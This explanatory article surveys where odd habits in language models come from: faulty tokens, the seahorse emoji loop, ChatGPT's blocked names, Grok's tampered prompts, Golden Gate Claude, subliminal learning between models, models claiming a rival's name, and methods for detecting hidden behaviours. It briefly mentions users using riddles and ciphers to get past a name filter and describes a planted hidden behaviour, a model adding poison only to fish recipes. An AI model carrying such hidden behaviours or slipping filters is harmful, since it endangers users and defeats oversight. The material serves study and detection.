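OpenAI's open *gpt-oss* models use a tokenizer that extends the one for GPT-4o and o4-mini and has 201,088 tokens, according to the company's documentation. Finke (2025), in *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*, found about 936 tokens (0.5%) with very short embeddings, which suggests that they never occurred in training. Nearly all were reserved special tokens or bytes that valid text can't contain, so users would rarely encounter them.

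The tokens that did cause trouble had unusually long embeddings. They included Chinese lottery and pornography phrases and words in Abkhaz, a language of the Caucasus. When Finke asked GPT-5 to repeat the Abkhaz word for "population", it replied with a Malayalam word that apparently means "people". A model with no information about the token would be unlikely to come that close, so GPT-5 seems to have seen the word often enough to learn roughly what it means, but not often enough to learn the string itself. A search for short embeddings alone would miss such cases, and a reader of the post warned that too many things affect an embedding's length for it to be conclusive.

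As a control, Finke asked Claude 4 about 50 of the Chinese phrases, and it always answered correctly, while OpenAI's models failed on many of them. One likely reason is that Anthropic uses a different tokenizer, although its training data may also have contained more of this text.

### The seahorse emoji

Models have a concept of a seahorse emoji but no vocabulary entry for one, the reverse of an under-trained token, which is a vocabulary entry that the model has no concept for. On 6 September 2025 a post on X showed GPT-5 failing to acknowledge that no such emoji exists, according to SeahorseBench's *Seahorse Benchmark*, a hobby project that the post inspired. Models asked to show the emoji would agree, print a fish or a horse, correct themselves, and try again, sometimes many times.

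Many people are also sure they remember a seahorse emoji. *Long time no sea* (2026), by a blogger who researches the history of emoji, states that neither Unicode nor the well-known Japanese sets of 1997 and 1999 ever had one, though it claims that one existed about a decade earlier. Theia Vogel, a programmer quoted in duncan.dev's *LLMs and the seahorse emoji* (2025), suggests that models may have learned the belief from these people. Models may also have generalised from the many other sea animals in Unicode. A formal proposal for a seahorse emoji failed in 2018.

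The false belief explains why a model says yes, and Brian Huang's account, quoted in *Is there a seahorse emoji?*, explains what happens next. Each layer of the model adds to a long row of numbers called the residual stream. After the last layer, the output head compares this row with a row for each token. It multiplies the two rows number by number and adds up the products. The higher the total, the better the match and the more probable the token. To write a fish emoji, the layers combine "fish" with "emoji", and the result matches the row for a real token. They combine "seahorse" with "emoji" in the same way, but no token's row matches both.

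Suppose the row encodes three features (emoji, sea creature and horse) and each feature a token shares multiplies its odds by 20. A seahorse emoji would share all three and be at least 20 times as likely as any other token. Without it, the tropical fish emoji, the horse face emoji and the plain word "seahorse" are equally likely, because each shares two features. Small differences in context then determine the output, which may be why models print different animals on successive attempts.

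Many tokenizers also split an emoji into pieces. In UTF-8, the tropical fish and the horse's face take four bytes each, and the first three are identical. A model can therefore output the bytes that begin most animal emojis, even though no last byte would complete a seahorse.

Once the wrong emoji is in the text, the model reads it as input and recognises a fish. People who write "here it is" and then show the wrong thing usually correct themselves, so a correction is the likely continuation. The correction doesn't change the model's belief or vocabulary, so the next attempt fails for the same reason. The earlier failures also become part of the text that the model continues, as in Gemini's self-reproach.

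Vogel supports the middle part of this account with the logit lens, a technique that applies the model's output head to the residual stream of an earlier layer, as if that layer were the last. In a Llama model, the intermediate results included "sea" and "horse" along with the opening bytes of an emoji. Spicker, a blogger who retells the analysis, concludes that a model can learn a good deal about the world without learning which tokens it can write.

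The logit lens shows that the combined concept is present but not that it causes the error. One could test whether it does by adding an output row for an invented seahorse token, built from "seahorse" plus "emoji", and checking whether the model chooses it and stops. Vogel also speculates that reinforcement learning teaches models about their own vocabulary because it trains them on their own output. If so, the loops should become rarer with more of this training.

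It is unclear how many 2026 models still do this. *Long time no sea* mentions in passing in July 2026 that chatbots spiral over the emoji, but doesn't test it. Artificial Analysis' *Seahorse*, a page of stored answers from late 2025, shows two unnamed models correctly replying that no official seahorse emoji exists, while another offers to insert one. Correct answers may also prove little by now, since newer models' training data probably includes text about the seahorse emoji. A fairer test would ask for another plausible animal emoji that doesn't exist.

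### Names that ChatGPT could not write

At the end of November 2024, users discovered that ChatGPT couldn't write the name "David Mayer". It began an answer, stopped at the name and displayed an error. People tried riddles and ciphers to get round this, and some suspected that David Mayer de Rothschild, of the banking family, had asked OpenAI to remove him. OpenAI told reporters that one of its tools had mistakenly flagged the name and kept it out of responses. Within days ChatGPT could write it again.

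Other names continued to stop ChatGPT, including Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley and Guido Scorza. Hood, an Australian mayor, had threatened to sue OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely described him as a criminal. Turley, an American law professor, had publicly complained that ChatGPT invented an accusation against him. Scorza sat on the board of Italy's data protection authority. It seems that OpenAI deliberately kept a list of blocked names and included "David Mayer" by mistake, but the company didn't explain what the list was for or how that name got on it.

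The strongest evidence for a filter is that the names caused no trouble through OpenAI's API, the interface developers use, as Ars Technica reported in December 2024. If the models had learned to avoid these names, they should have avoided them there too. Trained refusals also tend to vary in wording and depend on the question, whereas ChatGPT stopped at the name whatever the conversation was about.

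A filter can also react to combinations that no person would think of blocking. Austin's Nerdy Things' *I sent Claude Opus 5 “- – -”* (2026) describes sending Anthropic's API an unfinished heading, "Maintenance Log 447: The Cartographer of". The service refused all 12 requests, but it refused none of the 12 sent without the number and none of the 12 with a blacksmith in place of the cartographer. Some of the refused answers contained a single visible character, although the service had counted 45 to 70 tokens of output, so the model had evidently written more and a separate check had withheld it. Nobody has explained what the check reacted to.

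### Grok and its instructions

On 14 May 2025 Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies about baseball and other unrelated subjects. xAI said the next day that someone had changed the reply bot's prompt without authorisation at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, directing the bot to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI did not name the person. It promised stricter reviews and round-the-clock monitoring, and began publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code.

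The timing fits this explanation well. The habit appeared within hours, had a single theme and disappeared the same day, without a new model. But the published prompts can't confirm the cause, because xAI released them after removing the change.

Some of Grok's replies stated that its creators had instructed it to treat the genocide as real. The prompt is part of a model's input, so a model's statements about its instructions are better evidence than its statements about its training. They are still weak evidence, because models also make up instructions when users press them for an explanation.

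On 8 July 2025 Grok praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic remarks about a Jewish-sounding surname. This time the published prompts included a possible cause, a line xAI had added two days earlier telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims as long as they were well substantiated. xAI deleted the line on 8 July.

In its apology on 12 July, xAI blamed other instructions. The company wrote that an update on the night of 7 July had brought back outdated code, which was active for 16 hours. The code included instructions for Grok to be blunt, not to worry about offending people who are politically correct, and to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. xAI said it had identified these lines by experimentally removing parts of the instructions, and that the problem was independent of the underlying language model.

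Removing one instruction at a time is the right experiment, but xAI published no results from it. The public prompts confirm that the line about political incorrectness was added and later removed. They don't confirm the update, its 16-hour duration or the effect of any particular sentence. The historian Angus Johnston objected that in one widely shared exchange, nobody had posted anything bigoted before Grok did, so Grok can't simply have been copying the thread's tone.

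The claim that the language model played no part is also hard to accept. A prompt can only bring out what a model can write and won't refuse to write, and many assistants given the same instructions would be rude at worst. To test whether the model contributed, one could give several companies' models the restored instructions and the same posts, then count the antisemitic replies. If only Grok produced them, its training would be partly responsible.

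### Golden Gate Claude

Anthropic once deliberately gave a model a fixation without adding an instruction, a filter or further training. In May 2024 its researchers described how they broke down the internal activity of Claude 3 Sonnet into millions of features, patterns that each tend to respond to one subject. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, whether the model was reading about it in English or another language or looking at a picture of it. Two days later the company let the public talk to a version of the model with this feature permanently turned up.

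The change itself is simple. Call the model's activity at one layer h, the direction of the bridge feature d and the feature's current strength a. Anthropic replaced h with:

h + (c − a) × d

Here c is a fixed strength, set in the published experiment to ten times the highest value the researchers had seen the feature reach on its own. Most text has nothing to do with the bridge, so a is usually zero and the model gets the same large push at every token.

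When a user asked how to spend ten dollars, Golden Gate Claude recommended driving across the bridge and paying the toll. Asked for a love story, it wrote one about a car that longed to cross the bridge. In the researchers' own experiment, the model said it was the bridge when asked about its physical form.

This shows that a steady push along one internal direction is enough to make a model fixate on a subject. The fixation affected the model's answers on unrelated subjects and even its description of itself, but its sentences remained fluent. Anthropic produced this effect without relying on raters who favored bridges or adding any texts about them.

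It does not prove that accidental fixations arise in this way. A feature at ten times its natural maximum is far outside ordinary use, and it was amplified equally in every conversation, whereas accidental habits often depend on context. OpenAI's models mentioned goblins especially often under the Nerdy prompt, and Claude's use of the name Marcus Chen depended on the character's occupation.

Counts of goblins or bridges in the outputs also can't show whether a reward or an intervention inside the model made the word frequent. In the formula used for the goblins, a reward advantage adds advantage ÷ β to the log-odds of an answer. An intervention inside the model that adds the same amount would make the word just as frequent.

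Some evidence suggests that training can leave a similar push behind. Fine-tuning a model on one narrow subject shifts its internal activity even on random text, and adding that shift to the activity makes the model write text like the fine-tuning data. Commercial assistants learn from a much broader mixture of data, so an accidental habit may leave a weaker or more scattered trace. OpenAI could look for a goblin feature in GPT-5.4, compare its strength with that in an earlier model, and turn it down to see whether the model stops mentioning goblins.

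### Telling these causes from training

A quirk of Claude Opus 5 shows how to separate the causes, because people suspected nearly all of them. In July 2026, users noticed that the model answered almost empty messages with long, unrelated texts. In *Opus 5 Glitch Text*, Hruss (2026) first thought Claude was revealing other users' prompts, then that it was continuing an unfinished message as a pretrained model would. Tang and colleagues cite Hruss's post as an example of a glitch token.

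The blog Austin's Nerdy Things tested the habit with more than 1,300 requests. Claude ran the tests and drafted the analysis, so the findings call for some caution, but the blogger published every response.

The first check is to change the spelling, since a faulty token affects the model only when the exact string appears. Three hyphens produced answers averaging 1,326 tokens, two hash signs 1,849 and three underscores 666. The HTML tag for a horizontal line, which means the same as three hyphens, had no such effect. The effective strings are all formatting marks in Markdown, a simple notation for documents, so a single faulty token can't explain the effect.

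Testing a model through a second route helps to expose filters and faults in the surrounding software. The blogger got the same behaviour through Amazon's cloud service and directly from Anthropic, whereas the David Mayer block affected ChatGPT but not the API. The theory of leaked prompts failed because text from a stranger's conversation wouldn't fit the user's own words as exactly as some answers did. After a message that ended in "layout: post", some answers began with "_id", which turned the user's last word into "post_id". Asking Claude about the text didn't help, because it consistently told Hruss that the text had come from the user.

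Deleting the system prompt is not enough to show whether it causes a habit. This habit appeared *without* a system prompt in 7 to 10 out of 12 attempts, and a prompt telling Claude that it was chatting with a user reduced it to 0 out of 24. With the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", it still appeared in 9 out of 12. A habit can therefore depend on the prompt even though it comes from the model's weights. An investigator should also give the suspect prompt to another developer's model. If that model shows the same habit, the prompt is probably sufficient to cause it.

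Timing is often the easiest evidence to get. A company can change a prompt or a filter at any time, as xAI's 3:15 a.m. edit shows, but the weights change only when it installs a new version. A habit that starts or stops while the version stays the same almost certainly has a cause outside the weights. Outsiders can check this best through an API that offers fixed, dated versions, because companies sometimes replace the model behind a chat website without announcing it. Most of these checks would miss deliberate steering like Anthropic's, because it involves no prompt and can affect every route to the model.

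After the checks, training remained the most likely source of Opus 5's behavior. The model learned to continue documents before it learned to hold conversations, and a lone formatting mark looks more like the start of a document than a question. It also wrote about familiar subjects. Many of the texts were about cartographers, and one title it invented was "El Cuidador de Faros", Spanish for "The Lighthouse Keeper".

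## Habits passed from one model to another

A model can also pick up a habit from another model. The most direct route is distillation, in which a developer trains a "student" model to imitate a "teacher" model's answers. Something similar happened at OpenAI when earlier outputs from its own models that mentioned goblins ended up among GPT-5.5's fine-tuning examples. Habits can also spread through the web, because people publish chatbot text, including its invented experts, and developers collect those pages for pretraining. During reinforcement learning, a model acting as judge can shape a student through its scores, even if the student is never trained on the judge's text.

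A model's ordinary answers contain many of its habits. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained a program to tell whether ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini or DeepSeek had written a text. It was right 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Word choice explained most of this, but the patterns persisted even after another model rewrote, translated or summarised the texts. A developer who trains a model on paraphrased answers from a rival's model would therefore probably still pass on some of the rival's style.

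### Owls in lists of numbers

In July 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that one model can pass a preference to another through text unrelated to that preference, an effect they called subliminal learning. They told a teacher model in its system prompt that it loved owls, then had it continue lists of random numbers. They filtered out every answer that contained anything but numbers. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on the remaining lists, without the owl prompt, and this student came to prefer owls too.

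Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with several animals. They trained each student on 10,000 lists, then asked it 50 questions about its preferences, 100 times each. Before training, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. The result after training on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher depended heavily on the system prompt:

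| System prompt in training | System prompt in testing | Highest share of answers mentioning wolves |
|---|---|---|
| "You are Qwen…" | Same | 50.4% |
| "You are Qwen…" | Empty | 13.1% |
| "You are ChatGPT…" | Same | 97.9% |
| "You are ChatGPT…" | "You are Qwen…" | 1.0% |
| Empty | Same | 19.9% |

The 8.9% baseline may not be the fairest comparison, because the prompt alone changes how often wolves come up. Students trained under a different prompt mentioned wolves in at most 2.6% of answers when tested with Qwen's prompt. The rise to 50.4% is even larger when measured from that figure.

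All the students in the table learned through LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning that freezes the model's weights and trains a small set of added ones. The rank sets how many weights are added. With Qwen's own prompt, the share was 1.0% at rank 2, peaked at rank 32 and fell to 10.3% at rank 512. When Nief and colleagues trained all the weights, the effect disappeared. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, also found the effect only with low-rank training. Cloud's team had obtained its most consistent results through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, but OpenAI doesn't disclose how that service trains a model.

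Nief and colleagues found no subliminal learning in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, but Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, report that their Llama students chose the teacher's animal almost 100% of the time. Hadley and Gultepe used three times as many lists and searched for the best training settings for each model. Their result shows that Llama can learn this way, so Nief and colleagues probably failed to find the effect because of their settings.

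To test whether any list of numbers would have this effect, Blank and colleagues also trained students on numbers from a teacher with a neutral prompt. They measured how closely the shift in each student's internal activity matched the direction of the shift that the animal prompt had produced in the teacher. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the similarity stayed at about 0.1 for the neutral students and rose steadily for the others.

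The numbers don't seem to contain clues to the animal that a reader could decode. Shuffling the numbers within each answer destroys the effect. Hadley and Gultepe also added random noise to the weights of the model that served as both teacher and student, and the transfer became 1.9 times stronger in Google's Gemma 2B and 1.3 times stronger in Llama. If a cat-loving teacher wrote more nines because cats have nine lives, the noise should have blurred that association and weakened the transfer. The noise seems to have created more accidental links between animals and numbers, which teacher and student shared, though it may also have made the models easier to influence.

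### Why the starting point matters

The reason for the effect is clearest in a much smaller network. In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, Li, Ying and colleagues (2026) analyse a network that recognises handwritten digits. Besides a score for each digit, it has extra outputs that mean nothing and are not trained when the teacher learns the digits. The student starts with the weights the teacher had before training and learns only to match the teacher's extra outputs on images of random noise. It never sees a labelled digit, yet it recognises digits well above chance.

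The argument has four steps:

1. Learning the digits changes the teacher's weights by some amount, Δ.
2. The extra outputs depend on many of the same weights, so they change too. If Δ is small, they change by about J × Δ, where J lists how strongly each output responds to each weight.
3. The student still has the old weights, so J × Δ is also the gap it has to close. One training step changes its weights by η × Jᵀ × J × Δ, where η is the step size and Jᵀ is J with rows and columns swapped.
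4. To compare the two changes, multiply them weight by weight and add up the products. The total is η times the squared length of J × Δ, and a square can't be negative.

Suppose a model has only two weights, and the teacher's weights changed by (3, 1). If one extra output rises by 1 for each unit of the first weight and falls by 2 for each unit of the second, the teacher's output rises by 3 × 1 + 1 × (−2) = 1. A student with the same starting weights raises its own output by moving its weights in the direction (1, −2). Its second weight moves the opposite way from the teacher's, but multiplying the two models' changes weight by weight and adding the results gives 3 × 1 + 1 × (−2) = 1. This total is positive, so on balance the student follows the teacher. In a student with different starting weights, the output might respond as (−2, 1) instead. Raising it would move the weights in that direction,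 and the total would be 3 × (−2) + 1 × 1 = −5, so the student would move away from the teacher.

This guarantee covers only the student's first step near the shared starting point, not a whole training run, as *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out. The guaranteed effect can also be zero or too small to matter. In language models, Blank and colleagues found that plain gradient descent, the method the argument assumes, did not transfer the preference. A few weights with very large gradients drowned out the signal, and recovering it required an optimiser that rescales the step for each weight.

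The researchers propose a more specific account for language models. The animal prompt pushes the teacher's internal activity in a roughly constant direction, much as Anthropic pushed Claude towards the Golden Gate Bridge, and the student learns a similar push. Undoing the student's change along that direction removed more than half of the behaviour it had acquired. The account also explains why unrelated models don't teach each other this way, since a push towards cats changes each model's choice of numbers differently. When the researchers gave OLMo 3 its own push for a trait, it became worse at predicting the numbers that Qwen had written with the same trait.

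Hadley and Gultepe found no such push in students whose teachers had received the animal in a prompt. Different measurements may explain part of the conflict, since they looked for a direction taken from requests like "Tell me about cats", while Blank's team used the shift that the teacher's actual prompt produced. But Hadley and Gultepe also failed to train a push directly on the numbers from prompted teachers, which is harder to reconcile with Blank's account.

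### A preference in a judge's scores

In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) tested whether a preference can pass from one model to another when the student sees none of the other model's text. Their students, small Llama and Qwen models, wrote lists of invented words or numbers. The judge was a copy of the student's own starting model, prompted or fine-tuned to favor one animal. It scored each list by how likely it was to write that list itself. Training compared eight attempts at each prompt and reinforced the ones with above-average scores.

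Most of what a student learns from such scores has nothing to do with animals. To isolate the part that does, Kim and Choi trained a second student from the same starting point, using a judge that preferred a different animal, and took half the difference between the two students' changes in preference. They did this for 48 combinations of student, type of judge, type of list and pair of animals, and dropped two because the student couldn't keep to the required format.

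In 17 of the remaining 46, the preference moved towards the judge's animal at a false-discovery rate of 5%, so about one of the 17 is probably a false alarm. Students in six of the 17 had written only numbers. The signal in the syllable lists is easier to explain, because the judges favoured invented words that shared letters with their animal's name. In the number lists, naming an animal in the judge's prompt slightly biased the judge towards larger or smaller numbers.

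The effects are small. A value of 0.035 on the paper's scale means the odds of one animal's name against the other's differ by 7% between the two students, and the largest value, 0.082, means they differ by 18%. Kim and Choi also sampled full answers in 12 combinations, and none showed a reliable change in the chosen animal after they corrected for the number of tests.

They then removed the judge-specific part of the reward by having both judges score every list and training the students on the average of the two scores. The students changed as much as before, but the preference no longer transferred in either of the two combinations tested. Both students in a pair now received the same reward, so no systematic difference between them could arise, and the result only confirms that the measurement picks up nothing else. The more informative finding is that the transfer persisted when the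 researchers replaced the eight scores with their ranks, so a judge's ordering of the attempts is enough to transfer the preference.

The wording of the judge's prompt mattered greatly. One Llama student, writing numbers under judges prompted to love elephants or tigers, seemed to move *away* from its judge's animal, but not when the prompt expressed the same love in either of two other ways. In a test with six combinations, "You love" an animal produced transfer in five, "You hate" it in three, and "You have read about" it in two. Much of the effect evidently comes from naming the animal in the prompt, regardless of the attitude the prompt gives the judge.

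The other 29 combinations showed no clear transfer. Two estimates, for Llama with elephants and Llama with tigers, were about −0.04, but neither was clearly different from zero. When the judge came from the other model family, none of the 46 combinations showed transfer, and neither did any of 16 tests with larger judges. Those judges also had preferences, but they favoured different lists, so their scores did not push the student towards the animal.

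Kim and Choi also tried judges that favored rude, harsh or persuasive answers. After 80 training steps, the student had moved toward the judge's preference in four of the 12 combinations and away from it in two. The effect was weak, with the student's implied choices shifting by at most one percentage point.

A judge's *visible* taste could pass even to a student model unrelated to the judge. Any student that sometimes writes about goblins, for example, could learn to do so more often from a reward like the one for OpenAI's Nerdy personality.

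### Assistants that give a rival's name

The easiest borrowed habit to recognise is a model giving another model's name as its own. Around the start of 2025, users noticed that DeepSeek-V3 sometimes claimed to be ChatGPT. Neowin's *DeepSeek V3 has a problem it keeps claiming to be ChatGPT* quotes the model, when asked which model it was, answering "ChatGPT, based on the GPT-4 architecture." TechRadar's *DeepSeek just insisted it's ChatGPT* presents a similar exchange as sufficient proof that DeepSeek had copied OpenAI.

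By then, it was already common for models to identify themselves by the wrong name. *I'm Spartacus, No, I'm Spartacus* (Li, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) found this in seven of 27 models. When asked in Chinese, Google's Gemini-Pro had identified itself as Wenxin, a model from the Chinese company Baidu. The researchers compared the models' outputs, found them clearly different, and concluded that the wrong names came from hallucination, not copying. The differences rule out relabelled copies of another company's model, but a model trained on some of a rival's answers could still write quite differently from the rival.

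*Some models don't identify with their official name*, a March 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, describes a test of 102 models without a system prompt. Each model gave 56 answers, in English and Chinese, to questions like "What is your name?" and greetings like "hi". A little over a third named another model at least once (the post gives the count as 36 in one place and 38 in another). A model that gives a wrong name only 2% of the time has about a two-in-three chance of doing so at least once in 56 answers, so the rates for individual models are more informative. DeepSeek V3.2 Speciale gave a wrong name 77% of the time and Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, 39%. Kimi answered a plain "hi" by introducing itself as Claude. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave a wrong name only in Chinese, calling itself ChatGPT once and DeepSeek once.

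In *STEMMA*, Krishna and Jain (August 2026) reported a harder test. They hid the identity question in stories, puzzles or pictures and asked up to three follow-up questions if the model dodged it, so their rates are a poor guide to everyday use. MiniMax-M2.5 directly claimed a wrong identity in 82% of conversations, while GPT-5.4-Nano and Grok-4.1-fast almost never did. The rate fell from 61% for Kimi K2.5 to 11% for K2.6, and from 74% for Qwen3.5-Plus to 14% for Qwen3.6-Plus.

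### A rival's answers or the open web?

Some of these models may have learned the wrong name from answers their developers collected on purpose. On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026). If Claude named itself in one of every thousand exchanges, the developers would have collected more than 16,000 examples of an assistant calling itself Claude.

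The name may instead have come from ordinary web pages. After its Spark model produced answers naming OpenAI as its developer, iFlytek blamed data that many developers share. People have posted many ChatGPT conversations online, so a model trained on little text about its own name may call itself ChatGPT because that is the usual name for an AI assistant in its data.

Claude's mistakes in Chinese are the best evidence that models pick up wrong names from the web. Anthropic is unlikely to have trained Claude on DeepSeek's answers, and if it had, Claude should have given the wrong name in English too. A Chinese-language web full of DeepSeek conversations explains the pattern better. Kimi K2.5 is the best case for distillation, because web pages alone should have made it more likely to call itself ChatGPT than Claude, and Anthropic had separately accused its developer of distillation. Anthropic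 is a competitor, though, and its accusation doesn't explain the high rates for Qwen3.5-Plus or Step-3.5-Flash, whose developers it didn't name. DeepSeek-V3 calling itself ChatGPT fits both explanations equally well.

A wrong name is also weak evidence of deliberate copying because anyone who trains on Claude's answers can search them for "Claude" and delete or replace the name. A careful copier would therefore leave no such trace, and a model that names itself correctly may still have learned from a rival. Likewise, the drop in wrong names between Kimi K2.5 and K2.6 doesn't show that Moonshot changed where it gets its data. Krishna and Jain suggest that the newer versions had stronger training on their own identity.

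A better test would look for habits that the copier didn't think to remove. *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation* (2025) combines cases where models give the wrong name for themselves with a measure of how similar two models' answers are, but similar answers can also come from shared web data. Habits specific to one version would be stronger evidence of copying. A rival model that favoured Elena Vasquez and several of Claude Sonnet 4's other default names for invented people would probably have learned from that version.

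### Which habits can cross between companies

A quirk can pass from one company's model to another's only if it is visible in the text that the second model learns from or is rewarded for. Hidden transfer through number lists or judges' scores had little or no effect between unrelated models. Visible text could explain wrong names, stock phrases and favourite characters such as OLMo 3's Elara, but not tokenizer faults, which depend on each model's own vocabulary.

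The hidden routes matter more within one company, where a new model may start from the same weights as the model that writes its training data or scores its answers. In that case, deleting every mention of goblins from the older model's answers might not stop the new model from picking up the habit of mentioning them. It is unknown how much this happens in practice, because in the experiments with open models the transfer through text disappeared when researchers trained all the weights.

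Two companies' models can also share a habit because their training text or their raters' preferences overlap. In that case, the habit should appear in both models at about the same time, and neither should show the other's remaining quirks. Claude's habit of telling users to go to bed would be a good one to watch, because a rival's model should start doing the same if it is trained on enough of Claude's long conversations from 2026.

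## Finding a quirk and removing it

Most of the quirks described so far were discovered because someone noticed an odd word or remark, as with OpenAI's goblins, and nobody counted how often it appeared until then. Anyone could now check a rival's model for Claude's bedtime advice, but only because Claude's users had already complained about it. Researchers have since developed methods that depend less on luck, though each finds some kinds of habit much more easily than others.

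### Counting words against a baseline

The simplest way to find a quirk is to count words and phrases in a model's output and compare their rates with those in other text. A comparison with an earlier version's output shows what has changed, and a comparison with human writing also reveals habits that all the versions share.

For *AI Tells* (2026), the digital marketing agency Graphite took human-written articles on 9,974 topics, all published before ChatGPT's release, and had ten models write about the same topics. According to Punto Informatico, the models received only summaries of the articles, so they couldn't copy the original wording. Graphite then counted words, phrases and "frames", which are word patterns with gaps of up to three words, such as "why _ matters". Graphite calls any of these a tell if it passes a frequency threshold and a model uses it at least twice as often as the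 human writers do.

Such thresholds exclude flukes but also rare quirks. Graphite's online comparison of the models lists a term only if it appears in at least 250 articles (2.5%) by one model or by the human writers. It also omits terms the human writers never used, because calculating their ratio would mean dividing by zero. A word that appears in one answer out of a thousand would fail the first condition, and an invented name like Elara Voss would probably fail both.

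Someone who already suspects a particular word doesn't need a threshold, but still needs a large sample. If the word appears in none of n answers, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence. For example, finding no "goblin" in 10,000 answers rules out only rates above roughly 1 in 3,300.

Testing single answers may also miss habits that build up over a long session. One programmer's impression is that Claude's pet phrases become more frequent when it has "had more time with itself" (slhck.info, 2026), as we would expect from self-conditioning. We can't check this with Graphite's articles because each is a single piece of writing.

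### Letting the model choose the subject

An investigator who isn't looking for a particular word can give a model a nearly empty prompt and see what it writes. Kwon and Zou did this with 16 open models in *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (February 2026). They wrote 36 openings that suggest no subject, from "Actually," to bare punctuation, and collected 16,000 continuations per model. They left out the chat template, the markup that signals that a user has spoken and the model should reply. Another model then labelled each text by subject.

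The model families differed a great deal. OpenAI's GPT-OSS models wrote about programming or mathematics 52% of the time. DeepSeek's models wrote religious text 4.6% of the time, compared with less than 0.05% for GPT-OSS. Alibaba's Qwen models often wrote multiple-choice exam questions, and Kwon and Zou guess that this comes from exam material in the training data. Qwen's models got stuck repeating a phrase in 10.3% of their outputs, compared with 1.9% for DeepSeek's. Llama's repeated passages included working links to people's Facebook and Instagram accounts.

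These preferences may never show up in ordinary use. When Kwon and Zou put the chat template back, the models often just asked what the user wanted to discuss. The method is best for finding possible quirks, which someone then has to check by counting how often they appear in real conversations. It also works mainly on open models, because outsiders usually can't remove the template from a commercial assistant.

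### Comparing two versions automatically

In May 2026 Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, described a way to compare a model before and after a change without deciding in advance what to look for:

1. Both versions answer the same prompts, grouped by topic.
2. For each group, a language model reads about 20 pairs of answers and writes down how the two versions seem to differ.
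3. Another model, which doesn't know which version wrote what, uses that description to score answers that the first one never saw. The description survives only if the scores separate the versions better than chance would, after a correction for the number of descriptions tested.

Pope and colleagues tested the procedure by prompting Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to adopt 36 personas, and ran the comparison four times for each. In every run, at least one surviving description matched the persona, even though the researchers had left out the group of prompts about that persona. On average, 65% of the groups produced a match.

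One answer from each version could also be correctly told apart by their scores about 94% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Real changes to a model were harder to detect. On similar prompts, accuracy was 74% for a Llama model trained on reasoning traces from DeepSeek's R1, and 63% for a model in which researchers had edited stored facts.

A rare quirk would be even harder to detect. If a habit appears in a share f of the new version's answers, never in the old version's, and nothing else differs, the best possible score is 50% + f/2. The weakest difference that survived in one of the fact-editing tests scored 57.7%, which corresponds to a habit present in about 15% of answers. A habit of mentioning goblins in one of every thousand answers would score at most 50.05%. Larger samples would help with the scoring, but the 20 answers shown to the model that writes the descriptions would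 still have only a 2% chance of including a goblin.

### Asking the model about its own habits

Asking an assistant directly about its habits usually produces general claims about being helpful. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (Kutsyk and Zieliński, July 2026) describes a method for getting a more informative answer from a fine-tuned model.

The researchers record the model's internal activity on up to 500 of the prompts it was fine-tuned on, then subtract its average activity on ordinary prompts. The difference should point in the direction of whatever the model learned. They then train a small add-on that keeps the activity partly in that direction while the model completes sentences such as "One thing a user might find unusual is that, in some replies, I". A further constraint keeps the description in English, because a model that has learned to switch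 to French might otherwise answer in French.

Kutsyk and Zieliński tried this on seven behaviours planted in Qwen3 14B. In one, the model added a poisonous ingredient only to fish recipes. The method got the model to report all seven behaviours, at least some of the time. An earlier method, which trains a single add-on using many models with known behaviours and then applies it to new models, ranged from complete success to none. Where it failed, over 95% of its reports described a behaviour the model didn't have. The new method roughly halved the rate of false reports.

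This approach is prone to false reports because the unfinished sentence presupposes that something is unusual. Kutsyk and Zieliński checked that the direction mattered by replacing it with a random one, and the reports disappeared.

The method needs both the model's weights and its fine-tuning data, so in practice only a developer could apply it to a commercial assistant. Its success may also depend on how common the behaviour is in the data. In the planted cases shown, at least 30% of the examples contained the behaviour. If one example in a thousand mentioned a goblin, a random sample of 500 would contain none about 61% of the time, and the average would reflect everything else the model had learned.

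### Searching for rare extremes

Some failures are too rare to appear in an ordinary sample. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, September 2026) adapts a technique engineers use to estimate the probability of rare structural failures. The method starts with random prompts and scores each answer for the behaviour in question. It keeps the prompts with the most extreme answers, varies them slightly, and accepts only variants whose answers meet a set threshold. Then it raises the threshold and repeats the process.

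The probability of the final event is the product of the probabilities at each stage. If every stage keeps the top 10%, three stages reach answers that only 1 in 1,000 random prompts would produce (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001). Eshra and colleagues report estimates from as few as 200 prompts. A random sample of 200 prompts would produce a 1-in-10,000 event only about 2% of the time.

The method found extremely long answers in ten open models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and endless repetition in the open ones. Both behaviours come in degrees, which lets the search improve a prompt step by step. It wouldn't work on mentions of goblins, because an answer either mentions one or doesn't. With an open model, one could instead score the probability the model gives to the word "goblin". The prompts are strings of tokens chosen by a mathematical rule, unlike anything people type, so the resulting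 probabilities of a behaviour are useful for comparing models but don't estimate how often users will see it.

### Screening the training data

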